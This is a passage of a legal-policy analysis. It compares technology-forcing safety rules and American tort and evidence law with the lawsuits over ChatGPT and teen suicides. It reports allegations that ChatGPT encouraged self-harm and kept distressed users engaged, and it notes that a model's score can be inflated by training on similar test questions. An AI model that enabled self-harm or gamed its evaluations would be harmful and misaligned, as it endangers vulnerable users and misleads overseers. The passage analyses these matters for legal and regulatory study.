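A recent American car-safety rule lies between the two kinds of standard. Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2021 Congress ordered a minimum standard for it, and in May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued one. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes its requirements. A car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for another vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA expected the rule to prevent at least 360 deaths and 24,000 injuries a year.

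Carmakers complained to Congress in June 2024 that, according to NHTSA's own data, only one of the vehicles it had tested met the rule's stopping requirements. NHTSA kept the requirements and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to meet them. The rule required little more of that one car's maker than it had already achieved, but it was close to technology-forcing for the other manufacturers, even though a competitor had shown that the main part was achievable.

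The industry also petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. The agency's response, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and refused most of the other requests. In January 2025 the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked the D.C. Circuit to review the rule. The group's president called NHTSA's refusal "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive. The Trump administration took office three days after the lawsuit, and the court soon put the case on hold while officials reviewed the rule. The case was still on hold when Harris and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

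On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the rule is practicable and how often the systems brake for no reason. The 2029 deadline remains the law until the agency adopts the change. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calling the delay unnecessary. The group found it particularly strange because the Transportation Department is also speeding up approval of driverless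 cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

Eight days after the proposal, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from a research institute that insurers fund, announced that 20 manufacturers had kept a voluntary promise to put automatic braking on nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. Almost every new car therefore has the device, but the regulator doubts that carmakers can make it work well enough by 2029. A chatbot may likewise have a self-harm filter that doesn't work well enough. A rule that only requires a safeguard is much easier to satisfy than one that also requires it to pass a demanding test, such as automatic braking in the dark at 60 miles an hour.

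### The car that nobody could build

Congress had first tried to clean up car exhaust with a feasibility standard, which from 1965 let federal officials set limits in line with existing technology. Progress was slow. In 1967 the secretary of health, education and welfare complained that pollution controls tended to "meander along" until a regulation pulled them forward. Johnson (2016) notes in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* that Chrysler's director of emission control published a paper in 1969 called "We've done the job—What's next?"

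At the end of 1970 Congress gave the industry a target instead. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than the limits for 1970 models allowed. EPA set the new limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, and a car had to meet them for 50,000 miles. No carmaker could do that. Congress knew it was taking a risk and allowed what Senator Howard Baker called one "realistic escape hatch". EPA could suspend the limits for a single year if the suspension was essential to the public interest, the company had made every good-faith effort, and effective technology was not available in time. The findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the problem, also had to be consistent with that conclusion.

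Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied in the spring of 1972, and EPA refused them all. Four of them sued. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), carmakers and their suppliers had tested 500 vehicles, but only one had met the limits and none had completed the full 50,000 miles. The Academy had concluded that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", though it thought the larger companies might succeed under certain conditions.

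EPA's case therefore depended on a prediction, which it made with a simple formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The outcome depended on the second number. For Ford's cars, EPA used factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which implied that the cars would become cleaner as they aged. The Academy had used 2.5. With EPA's factor, a car that emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles and pass easily. With the Academy's factor, the same car would emit 0.75 grams and fail by a wide margin. EPA never explained why there should be no deterioration.

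The prediction for General Motors was weaker still. GM had concentrated on a different kind of catalyst, so none of its test cars had the system that EPA considered best. EPA took GM cars with no catalyst and estimated how they would perform with one, mainly from durability tests on Ford's cars. An AI regulator would do the same if it assumed that a safeguard OpenAI had built would work equally well on another company's model. Models differ widely in how closely they follow their system prompts, which suggests that such an estimate could be far off.

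### Who bears the risk of a wrong prediction

The court accepted much of EPA's position. "Available" technology did not have to exist when a company applied, because engineers could keep improving their designs during the two years before production. EPA could also accept a smaller choice of cars as long as the industry met basic demand, because the "driving preferences of hot rodders" did not outweigh clean air.

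But the court required support for the prediction, and it divided the burden of proof according to who held the information. The carmakers had to produce their test results. Once the results showed that no company had met the limits over the required distance, EPA had to show that its forecasting method was reliable. The companies had to prove their case only by a preponderance of the evidence.

The court reached this division by asking which mistake would do more damage. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that the agency should refuse the suspension because a mistaken refusal would be easier to correct than a mistaken suspension. He reasoned that EPA could relax the limits later if they proved impossible, but would lose the chance to enforce them if it suspended limits that turned out to be achievable.

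The judges thought relaxing the standards late would do serious harm, most of all to the company that had tried hardest to meet them. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If GM fell short in 1974, EPA would almost certainly lower the standards to what GM could manage, since roughly one American job in seven depended on the car and nobody would shut the industry down. Ford would by then have paid for equipment it no longer needed, and its cars would stall more and accelerate worse than GM's.

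According to the Academy, though, a year's delay would add little pollution, because the limits for 1974 had already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars. The strict limits might even increase pollution if drivers disliked the new models and kept their old, dirtier cars. The court concluded that wrongly refusing the suspension was the greater danger and sent the case back to EPA.

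In April 1973 EPA granted the extra year and set interim limits, which were stricter in California than elsewhere. The interim limits were still tight enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year came with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. EPA and then Congress granted further postponements. Carmakers generally did not have to reach the full 90% cut in hydrocarbons until the 1980 models, or in carbon monoxide until the 1981 models.

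The carmakers were right that they could not meet the 1975 deadline, but they could do far better than they were doing, as Congress believed. Johnson concludes that the companies probably would not have tackled emissions without regulation. This cannot be tested directly, but the five years under the milder law support her conclusion. She adds that the work later gained its own momentum, and engineers in the 1980s and 1990s used computers to control combustion, which no one had expected.

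### Where forcing succeeded and where it failed

The Supreme Court upheld technology-forcing in Union Electric Co. v. EPA (1976). Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan to meet national air standards. Union Electric, a Missouri power company, argued that its state's limits on sulphur dioxide were impossible to meet and that EPA should not have approved them. The Court ruled that EPA could not reject a state's plan for that reason. Johnson summarises the ruling as allowing states to set limits that no commercial technology could yet meet, if the air standards required them. Driesen notes that states may still consider claims of infeasibility when they write their plans.

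Johnson counts the power industry as a success. Later amendments required strict controls on new plants, and by about 1980 manufacturers were selling workable scrubbers that removed around 90% of the sulphur from smoke.

McGarity (1994), in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*, is less impressed by the act's record. States often failed to set strict limits, and EPA extended or ignored the deadlines because it was generally unwilling or unable to shut anyone down. Once companies understood this, the rules lost most of their power to force change. The water pollution laws of the same period greatly reduced discharges, but mostly by making companies add existing equipment at the end of the pipe.

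McGarity's best example of success is mirex, a pesticide used against the fire ants that were spreading across the American South. It caused cancer in laboratory mice, and an EPA survey found it in the body fat of many people in the region. Officials worried that there was no acceptable substitute. Lawyers for EPA and an environmental group answered that nobody would develop one while the government was giving mirex away. The parties agreed to phase it out over two years, and before then four companies had asked EPA to approve replacements. EPA was more cautious with another pesticide, chlordane, and let people keep using it against termites because the agency doubted that the industry could find a substitute quickly. McGarity thinks this was probably a mistake, since thousands of people were later exposed.

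The effort to take lead out of petrol went less smoothly. Catalytic converters stop working if lead gets into them, so EPA required filling stations to sell at least one unleaded grade. It also told refiners to cut the lead in petrol to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979, but postponed that deadline to 1982 during the energy crisis. An exemption for small refiners created a new business of "blenders", who sold cheap foreign petrol mixed with leaded fuel. The government then considered abandoning the programme, but EPA kept it after a national health survey found that lead in people's blood had fallen as they used less leaded petrol. Many drivers still kept putting leaded fuel into cars built for unleaded, because it was cheaper or they thought it performed better, and this ruined the converters.

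Judges have been more timid than legislators. In 1970, New York's highest court rejected a landowner's request to close a cement plant unless it solved its dust problem within 18 months, because the court doubted that the company could find a solution in time. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would probably meet similar reluctance if the safeguard does not yet exist.

### What AI has and lacks

These cases suggest four conditions that help a technology-forcing rule to work. AI meets some of them in part.

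| Condition | Car limits of the 1970s | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable target | Grams of pollutant per mile | Feasible for recognisable outputs, difficult for the quality of long conversations |
| A known test | A federal procedure, with results over 50,000 miles | Mostly developers' own tests |
| Rival suppliers | Competing carmakers and catalyst manufacturers | Competing developers, but outsiders can't retrain a private model |
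| A credible penalty with an escape valve | No certificate, no sale, with a one-year suspension | Some large fines, seldom tied to a required success rate |

A rule that sets a target should also specify how to test for it. Johnson cites the historian Lee Vinsel, who calls such rules performance standards because they combine a criterion with a testing protocol and leave companies free to choose their own design. For sexual images of real people, a regulator could specify a set of test requests and the maximum share that may produce such an image. The regulator would have more difficulty with conversations with people in distress, because it would first have to decide what a good answer is, and OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about that.

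In 1972, the EPA complained that carmakers had measured emissions by different procedures, changed engines without explanation and seldom repeated a test. AI developers' published scores have similar faults. A developer can also raise its score on a shared test by training a model on similar questions, as Anthropic's blackmail experiment showed. This was less of a problem for exhaust limits. An AI regulator would therefore need to keep some of the questions secret and replace them often.

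Suppliers matter because they have a reason to say a target can be met when the companies facing it have a reason to deny it. Makers of catalysts and similar devices ran 116 of the 500 vehicles in the EPA record, and EPA suggested that carmakers had slowed progress by not working closely with suppliers. An independent company can build a chatbot filter and show that it works, but it needs access from the developer to improve the model's training, so fewer outsiders could tell a regulator whether that kind of safeguard is feasible.

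The threat to close the car industry was too drastic for anyone to believe. The one-year suspension made the rule more credible, and the D.C. Circuit observed that a limited "safety valve" lets officials be stricter about everything else. A large fine, such as Ofcom can impose, is a more believable threat than a shutdown. But a penalty forces companies to develop new technology only if the law also sets a required result and a deadline for reaching it.

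The speed with which developers can change models can help justify a technology-forcing rule, though for a different reason than advocates usually give. In International Harvester, the court feared a mistaken refusal mainly because carmakers would have spent heavily on tooling before EPA relented. A developer can loosen a filter or rewrite a system prompt in a day. If a rule about such safeguards proved too strict, relaxing it would waste much less money and do less harm to the company that had complied first. If the rule came too late, some injuries, including deaths, would be permanent. George Allen's argument for erring on the strict side, which failed for cars, is therefore considerably stronger for these parts of an AI system. It is weaker for safeguards that require months of retraining, and it must be weighed against the people whom an overcautious chatbot would turn away before the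 rule was relaxed.

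## Later fixes and safer designs as evidence in court

In injury suits, American judges have long counted it against defendants that they did not use a better method that existed. The families suing AI developers rely on this reasoning.

### When a whole industry lags

The best-known case is The T.J. Hooper, decided by a federal appeals court in New York in 1932. In 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, but neither tug had a working receiver. The court found that a prudent captain who heard the forecast would have taken shelter.

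Most of the tug owner's competitors did not supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand rejected custom as the measure of care. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio cost little and worked reasonably well if the crew maintained it, so the tugs should have carried one.

An AI developer therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that no other chatbot had the safeguard. But Hand's conclusion also depended on the radio's price, its reliability and the finding that it would have kept the tugs out of the storm. An edited system prompt easily meets the price condition. Meeting the other two requires evidence of how often the edit works and whether it would have helped the injured person.

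In a later case, United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Hand expressed negligence as an inequality. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so B should be compared with (P₀ − P₁) × L, where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities without and with the precaution. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year, including the value of the harmless answers it blocks, and the loss is $10 million. If the safeguard cuts the yearly risk from 60% to 20%, it saves an expected $4 million, and the developer was negligent to leave it out. If it only cuts the risk to 40%, it saves $2 million, and the developer was not negligent. Proof that a fix was cheap is therefore not enough to show negligence without evidence of how much it would have reduced the risk.

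### A safer design

Product liability law applies similar reasoning to products. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The plaintiff generally has to describe the alternative and show that it was practical.

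California gives plaintiffs two other routes, which its Supreme Court set out in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury may consider how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users.

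The second test puts the burden of proof on the company, which usually knows most about what its product could have done. The first avoids the engineering questions, but in Soule v. General Motors (1994) the court restricted it to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. A developer could argue that the first test therefore doesn't cover how a language model balances sympathy against caution. The Raines argue that no ordinary consumer would expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then help him plan his death.

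### The saw that could have stopped

Osorio v. One World Technologies, which a federal appeals court in Boston decided in 2011, shows how a jury can find that a manufacturer had a duty to use an available safety technology. Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand on an inexpensive Ryobi table saw. By then, the inventor Stephen Gass had developed SawStop, which detects the electrical change when skin touches the blade and stops the blade within milliseconds. Gass had offered the device to the large saw makers several years earlier, and none had adopted it.

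One World, which made the saw, argued that SawStop would have made a light, cheap tool heavier and more expensive. It also said that Osorio was asking the jury to declare every saw without the device defective. The jury awarded him $1.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Massachusetts law required Osorio to show that an available design change would have reduced the danger without undue cost or interference with the saw's performance. The court held that the jury could decide whether the added price and weight were acceptable, and that One World was not excused just because nearly all manufacturers had also left the device out.

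The case resembles the suits over chatbots. A safer technique existed, the defendant could have learned of it, and the whole industry had declined to use it. But SawStop does one measurable thing, and an expert can demonstrate that it works. It is much harder to show what a different chatbot would have done over months of conversation. The extra cost to saw buyers was also fairly easy to estimate, while a chatbot that ends conversations about suicide may hurt some of the people it is meant to protect, and that harm is harder to estimate.

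Osorio's victory did not set a standard for the industry either. In a similar suit, Stollings v. Ryobi, an Illinois jury sided with the manufacturer, although an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013 because the defence had made improper arguments.

### What the Raines allege

The Raines propose an alternative design that they say OpenAI had already used. Their *First Amended Complaint* compares three versions of the company's guidelines for ChatGPT's behaviour.

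| Version | What the guidelines said about suicide and self-harm, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Listed content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" as inappropriate and told ChatGPT to refuse it |
| 8 May 2024 | Told ChatGPT to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation" |
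| 12 February 2025 | Left self-harm off the list of disallowed content, told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations", and kept the instruction never to quit the conversation |

OpenAI made the first change five days before it launched GPT-4o and the second about two months before Adam Raine died. The February version still included the rule that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm", but the Raines consider this useless when ChatGPT was also told to keep talking. They also say their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April because of the second change. The timing fits their claim but doesn't prove it, because he was also becoming more distressed.

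The Raines use a comparison with copyright as evidence that ChatGPT could have refused. The February guidelines still barred ChatGPT from producing copyrighted material, weapons instructions and sexual content involving minors. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement at a June 2025 hearing in a New York copyright case that it trains ChatGPT to recognise certain harmful requests and stop, so that "it won't provide an answer, even if it theoretically could". OpenAI had good reason to emphasise its control over the model in that case, because it was accused of copying books.

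Paragraph 164 concludes that safer alternatives were "both feasible and obvious", because ChatGPT had refused to engage on suicide "for years" and still refused other requests. It dates the removal of the refusal rule to February 2025, but earlier paragraphs date it to May 2024. GPT-4o was released to the public only after the May change. If the earlier date is right, the old rule never governed the model that Adam Raine used, and OpenAI's experience with the rule comes from older models.

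The 2022 guidelines are also weaker evidence than paragraph 164 makes them seem. They covered content that promotes or depicts self-harm, which is narrower than the complaint's paraphrase, "any discussion of suicide". A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless has not asked the model to promote or depict self-harm. Guidelines also show only what a company wanted its model to do, so the Raines would need old conversations or test results to prove that ChatGPT refused for years.

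The copyright comparison fits direct requests for information about methods better than the slow build-up of dependence that the complaint also describes. The Raines say OpenAI's software could have detected this pattern by analysing whole conversations. But they report that the last photograph their son uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk on OpenAI's detector. This supports their claim that the safeguards were poor, but it also casts doubt on how much the existing detector could have achieved.

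Besides damages, the parents want an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI adopt safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. This demand comes closest to a regulator's rule because it would govern future conduct. The judge would have to specify a safeguard precisely enough to enforce it.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT did not cause the death. In its filing, Bloomberg Law reports, OpenAI says the teenager told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal to support its account, according to The Decoder. The public therefore can't check either side's account of the conversations as a whole.

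A company is not liable for omitting a safeguard, even a clearly feasible one, if the safeguard would have changed nothing. ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. If the proposed alternative is a message recommending a crisis line, OpenAI can reply that he had already received many such messages. The Raines can reply that they are asking for the chatbot to stop, not to recommend help and then carry on. The number of these messages also suggests that ChatGPT often detected the danger, so OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the danger was undetectable.

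OpenAI also attributes the harm to the teenager's "misuse" and to unauthorised or unforeseeable use, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, which cites NBC News. The company's terms forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and forbid anyone to bypass its protective measures or use it for suicide or self-harm. These rules deserve some weight, particularly if a user deliberately tricked the safeguards. But California's consumer-expectations test covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. The complaint quotes Sam Altman as acknowledging that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach", which makes this use hard to call unforeseeable.

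The company has two further defences that do not depend on the facts of the conversations. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. It clearly protects a website that carries a user's comment, but whether it protects a chatbot company is less clear, because the company's own model writes the answer.

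OpenAI's other argument is that ChatGPT is a service, so strict product liability does not apply. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service and that it is unclear whether they will treat language models differently. According to the slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), calling a chatbot a product brings in a developed body of law that some consider "highly punitive". The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless.

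OpenAI's account of its training since early 2023 implies that the later guidelines did not remove a protection. A flat refusal may leave a desperate person feeling rejected, which is a serious medical argument for staying in the conversation. Under the risk-benefit test, that would count as a drawback of the Raines' design. But the argument supports sympathetic redirection much better than it supports answering questions about suicide methods, and a design could reply supportively while firmly refusing to discuss methods.

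### Where the suits stand

The Raine case remains part of a group of cases in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge coordinated twelve cases in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and a central question in all of them is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

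One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the father says the chatbot led his son to believe that someone of his character was "going to suffer".

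Related cases are going ahead in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg found that the state cases would not resolve all the claims in the federal suit. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit over the Florida State University shooting.

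On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI. Florida had filed its own in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by presenting harmful products as safe. They cite encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, the flattering style of some models and guardrails that users can easily get round. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a count over its testing of autonomous agents.

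Proof that OpenAI could control ChatGPT well helps the Raines' design claim, because it makes a safer design look feasible. A state suing for deception over false assurances benefits instead from proof that OpenAI's control was poor and that the company knew it. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safety training may degrade in long conversations, which gave it a possible defense against design claims but also gave the states evidence for deception claims.

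### Whether a later fix can count against the developer

A subsequent remedial measure is a repair or change, made after an injury, that would have made the injury less likely if made earlier. Many of the quick fixes in this debate look like such measures, and American courts restrict their use as evidence.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule is mainly meant to keep jurors from treating a repair as an admission of fault and to avoid punishing people for making things safer. But a judge may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible, proving that it was.

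Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice in March and the developer adds a filter in April. In federal court, the user can't use the filter to prove that the March version was defective. But if the developer testifies that no filter could have caught the advice, the user can use the April filter to rebut that testimony.

A developer can usually prevent this by conceding that the filter was feasible in March, so that feasibility is no longer in dispute. The committee that drafted the rule expected defendants to do this. The plaintiff gains the admission but loses vivid evidence, and still has to prove that the developer should have used the filter and that it would have prevented the harm. The concession only partly helps the argument from quick fixes, because the developer admits that it could have acted only in that case, and the jury may never hear how quickly or cheaply it acted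 later.

Courts disagree about when a defendant's testimony disputes feasibility. In Anderson v. Malloy (1983), a woman sued a motel after a man attacked her in her room. The owners testified that door peepholes would have given guests a false sense of security, and a federal appeals court held that this testimony allowed her to introduce evidence that they had later installed peepholes. Maryland's highest court took a narrower view in Tuer v. McDonald (1997). A patient had died after doctors stopped his blood thinner before surgery, and the hospital then changed its procedure. The doctors said that continuing the drug had seemed too risky, and the court treated this as a medical judgment, not a denial that they could have continued it.

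The disagreement could decide what a jury learns about a chatbot. A developer is likely to say that a stricter filter was possible but would have turned away people who needed to talk. The Maryland approach would then exclude evidence of a filter added later, while the approach in the motel case might admit it. Under either approach, a developer would be at greater risk if it claimed a technical limit. If OpenAI told a federal jury that it could not have made long conversations safer, the plaintiff could reply with the improvements the company announced in October 2025 and May 2026.

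### California's exception

The Raines' case is in a California court, where the rule is more favourable to them. The leading decision is Mosk (1974), in *Ault v. International Harvester Co*. In 1964 a Scout, an International Harvester vehicle, fell 500 feet into a canyon and seriously injured a passenger. He blamed metal fatigue in the aluminium alloy gearbox, while the company said the gearbox broke on impact. Three years after the accident the company switched to malleable iron, and the trial judge let the jury hear about the change. The jury awarded $700,000.

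California's Evidence Code bars the use of later safety measures to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". Justice Stanley Mosk, writing for six of the seven judges, held that this rule does not cover strict liability, under which the plaintiff only has to prove that the product was defective. He also thought the fear that such evidence would discourage repairs made little sense for a mass producer. Someone who owns a broken staircase might leave it unrepaired to avoid creating evidence, but a company that sells tens of thousands of vehicles would risk "innumerable additional lawsuits" and damage to its reputation if it left a defect unfixed. In Mosk's view, excluding the evidence would protect the manufacturer from liability without making anyone safer.

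Justice William Clark dissented. He argued that selling a defective product is culpable conduct because it breaches a legal duty, and that the reasons for excluding evidence of later repairs apply equally to manufacturers. A company may change a product because it learned of the danger only from the accident, or because it wants to save money or do more than the law requires. Carmakers alter hundreds of details every year, and treating each alteration as an admission would be absurd, but jurors hear about only one alteration and may give it decisive weight.

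Mosk's point about incentives applies strongly to the decision to fix an AI model, but less well to the decision to publish measurements of the fix. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can't leave a known danger in place just to keep evidence of a fix out of one old lawsuit. But OpenAI could have trained its October 2025 model without publishing estimates of the improvement, and those figures are far more useful to a plaintiff than the fact of an update. Ault is therefore more likely to make developers describe their repairs vaguely or avoid measuring them than to stop them from making repairs. The same worry arises when a statute attaches duties to research findings.

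Clark's point about ambiguous changes applies at least as strongly to chatbot updates. A new version of ChatGPT changes many behaviours at once, for commercial reasons as well as safety. A plaintiff would need internal documents or test results to show which part of an update addressed the danger. The targeted fixes are easier to interpret, since routing emotional conversations to a more careful model is clearly a safety measure and not a change of style.

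The Raines' suit includes both strict liability and negligence claims, so the same evidence may be admissible on one and restricted on the other. The judge can tell jurors to consider it only for the claim where it is admissible, although jurors may find that hard. The table shows how the rules would generally apply to the kinds of evidence in the case, leaving aside other grounds for exclusion such as unfair prejudice.

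| Evidence | California court, strict liability | California court, negligence | Federal court, either claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guidelines from 2022 and its existing copyright refusals | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| OpenAI's October 2025 update, made after the death | Allowed under Ault | Barred as proof of fault; may show feasibility | Barred as proof of fault or defect; may show feasibility if disputed |
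| A safeguard that another developer introduced | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |

The first row explains why the complaint relies so heavily on rules and refusals that OpenAI already had. They predate the death, so the restrictions on later repairs do not apply to them. But the complaint's example of a refusal, over *Empire of AI*, must come from after the death, because the book appeared in May 2025. The February guidelines are better proof of what OpenAI was already doing. The last row matters because most courts apply the restrictions only to a defendant's own repairs, not to changes by other companies. A plaintiff suing one developer could therefore point to another's filter.

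Whether a fix counts as a later repair also depends on when the victim was injured. OpenAI's October 2025 update came after Adam Raine's death but six months before Mathias Habib's. In the Habib case, it is part of the product's history, and either side can use it. The father can argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and how to reduce it, and the company can argue that it had taken serious precautions. OpenAI's May 2026 "safety summaries" came after both deaths. Because developers update their models so often, most fixes will soon predate someone's injury, and the protection for later repairs will matter less with each new case.

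OpenAI's April 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update has almost no relevance to the Raine case. OpenAI released the update, which made the model more flattering, about two weeks after the teenager's death and withdrew it within days. He never used that version, so withdrawing it could not have made his death less likely. At most, the rollback shows that OpenAI could replace a model quickly.

### Hindsight and the chance that a fix would have helped

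After a death, the danger that caused it looks obvious and the missing safeguard looks easy, even though the developer had faced many possible dangers without knowing which would cause harm. Negligence law tries to allow for this by asking what a careful company would have done with the knowledge it had at the time. The ruling in The T.J. Hooper fits that test because the radios and the weather broadcasts both existed before the tugs left port.

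California's risk-benefit test protects companies less. In Barker the court said a jury may decide "through hindsight" that a design carried excessive preventable danger. A company can then be liable for a danger it had no reason to foresee. Supporters of strict liability accept this because the company can spread the loss across its customers and the injured person can't. But to use a later fix as evidence of what the developer could have done at the time, the plaintiff also has to show that the technique was feasible before the injury. Restoring an old instruction easily meets this condition, while a safeguard that took 170 clinicians and months of training may not.

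A fix's average effect gives a rough idea of how hard causation can be to prove. The percentage by which a new version reduces bad answers is roughly the chance that it would have avoided a typical bad answer from the old one. Civil plaintiffs generally have to prove that their account is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The clinicians who compared OpenAI's October model with GPT-4o found that the newer model gave 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm, barely above that threshold. OpenAI's estimate from real use was 65%.

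No court would decide the case on those percentages alone. Adam Raine exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, so a better model would have had many chances both to respond well and to fail. GPT-4o's lower test scores in conversations suggest that his were harder than average. Even if a better model had avoided a bad answer, that might not have prevented his death. California's test is whether a defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which gives a jury more discretion than the percentages suggest.

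### Uncontrollable output and protected speech

A developer may also argue that the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech. A court that agreed might refuse to impose a duty to change those answers, even if the change was feasible and cheap.

The argument that a model's output is the developer's own expression is hard to reconcile with a claim that nobody can control what the model produces. The U.S. Supreme Court has protected the choices of publishers and social media companies about what to carry because those choices express something. A developer that calls the output its own expression therefore suggests that it shaped the output, and plaintiffs can use that as evidence that the model can be steered. It would also undermine its defence under Section 230. If it instead calls the output unpredictable, it weakens its claim to be the speaker.

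The positions can be partly reconciled. A developer could say that it sets a chatbot's general character, which is expressive, but can't foresee each sentence. That reasonably describes how these systems work. It is also close to Salvaggio's account of what companies control, which he offers as a reason to hold them responsible.

Garcia v. Character Technologies was the first prominent test of the speech defence. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech. This argument avoids much of the contradiction because it does not require the company to be the speaker. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, ruled that the company could raise its users' rights. But she was not prepared, at that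 early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because she thought the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She let most of the claims proceed.

She also allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. Her ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Judges in California do not have to follow it.

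Her distinction between the app and its ideas would still affect how plaintiffs present a safer design. Age checks, parental alerts and ending a conversation after repeated warnings are product features, and a court could require them without judging any opinion the chatbot expressed. The Habib family's complaint about dark philosophical statements is closer to an objection to ideas than their complaint that ChatGPT never ended the conversation, so it is more vulnerable to the speech defence. Instructions on methods fall between the two because they are only words, but a developer can block them without suppressing a point of view.

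## Feasibility and "state of the art" in AI laws

A verdict that a chatbot should have had a safer design binds only the company that lost the case. Depending on its wording, a statute can turn a safeguard that works at one company into a duty for the whole industry. Recent AI laws use terms from older safety law, such as "technically feasible", "reasonable" and "state of the art", but these terms do not have the same meaning in every law.

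### High-risk systems in the EU

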